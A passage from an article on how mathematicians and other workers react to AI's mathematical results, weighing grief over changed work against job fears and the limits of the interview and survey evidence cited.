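Grief of this kind differs from perceived threat. A famous professor can mourn a way of working without fearing for his salary, while a researcher on a two-year contract may be excited by the new results but afraid of unemployment. Avigad told Understanding AI that early-career mathematicians are generally more anxious because they are less established. That article draws on conversations with just over 20 people at a congress in July, before the most dramatic results, and reporters tend to quote people with strong feelings. None of this gives a percentage to compare with the one from Collett's survey of British novelists.

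The Reddit finding shouldn't be used as evidence about research mathematicians in late 2026. It may still describe engineers or actuaries, whose jobs include much besides mathematics, but the more recent survey by Hartley and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. In its data up to March 2026, workers who used AI for mathematics were more likely than average to be in the more fearful half of AI users.
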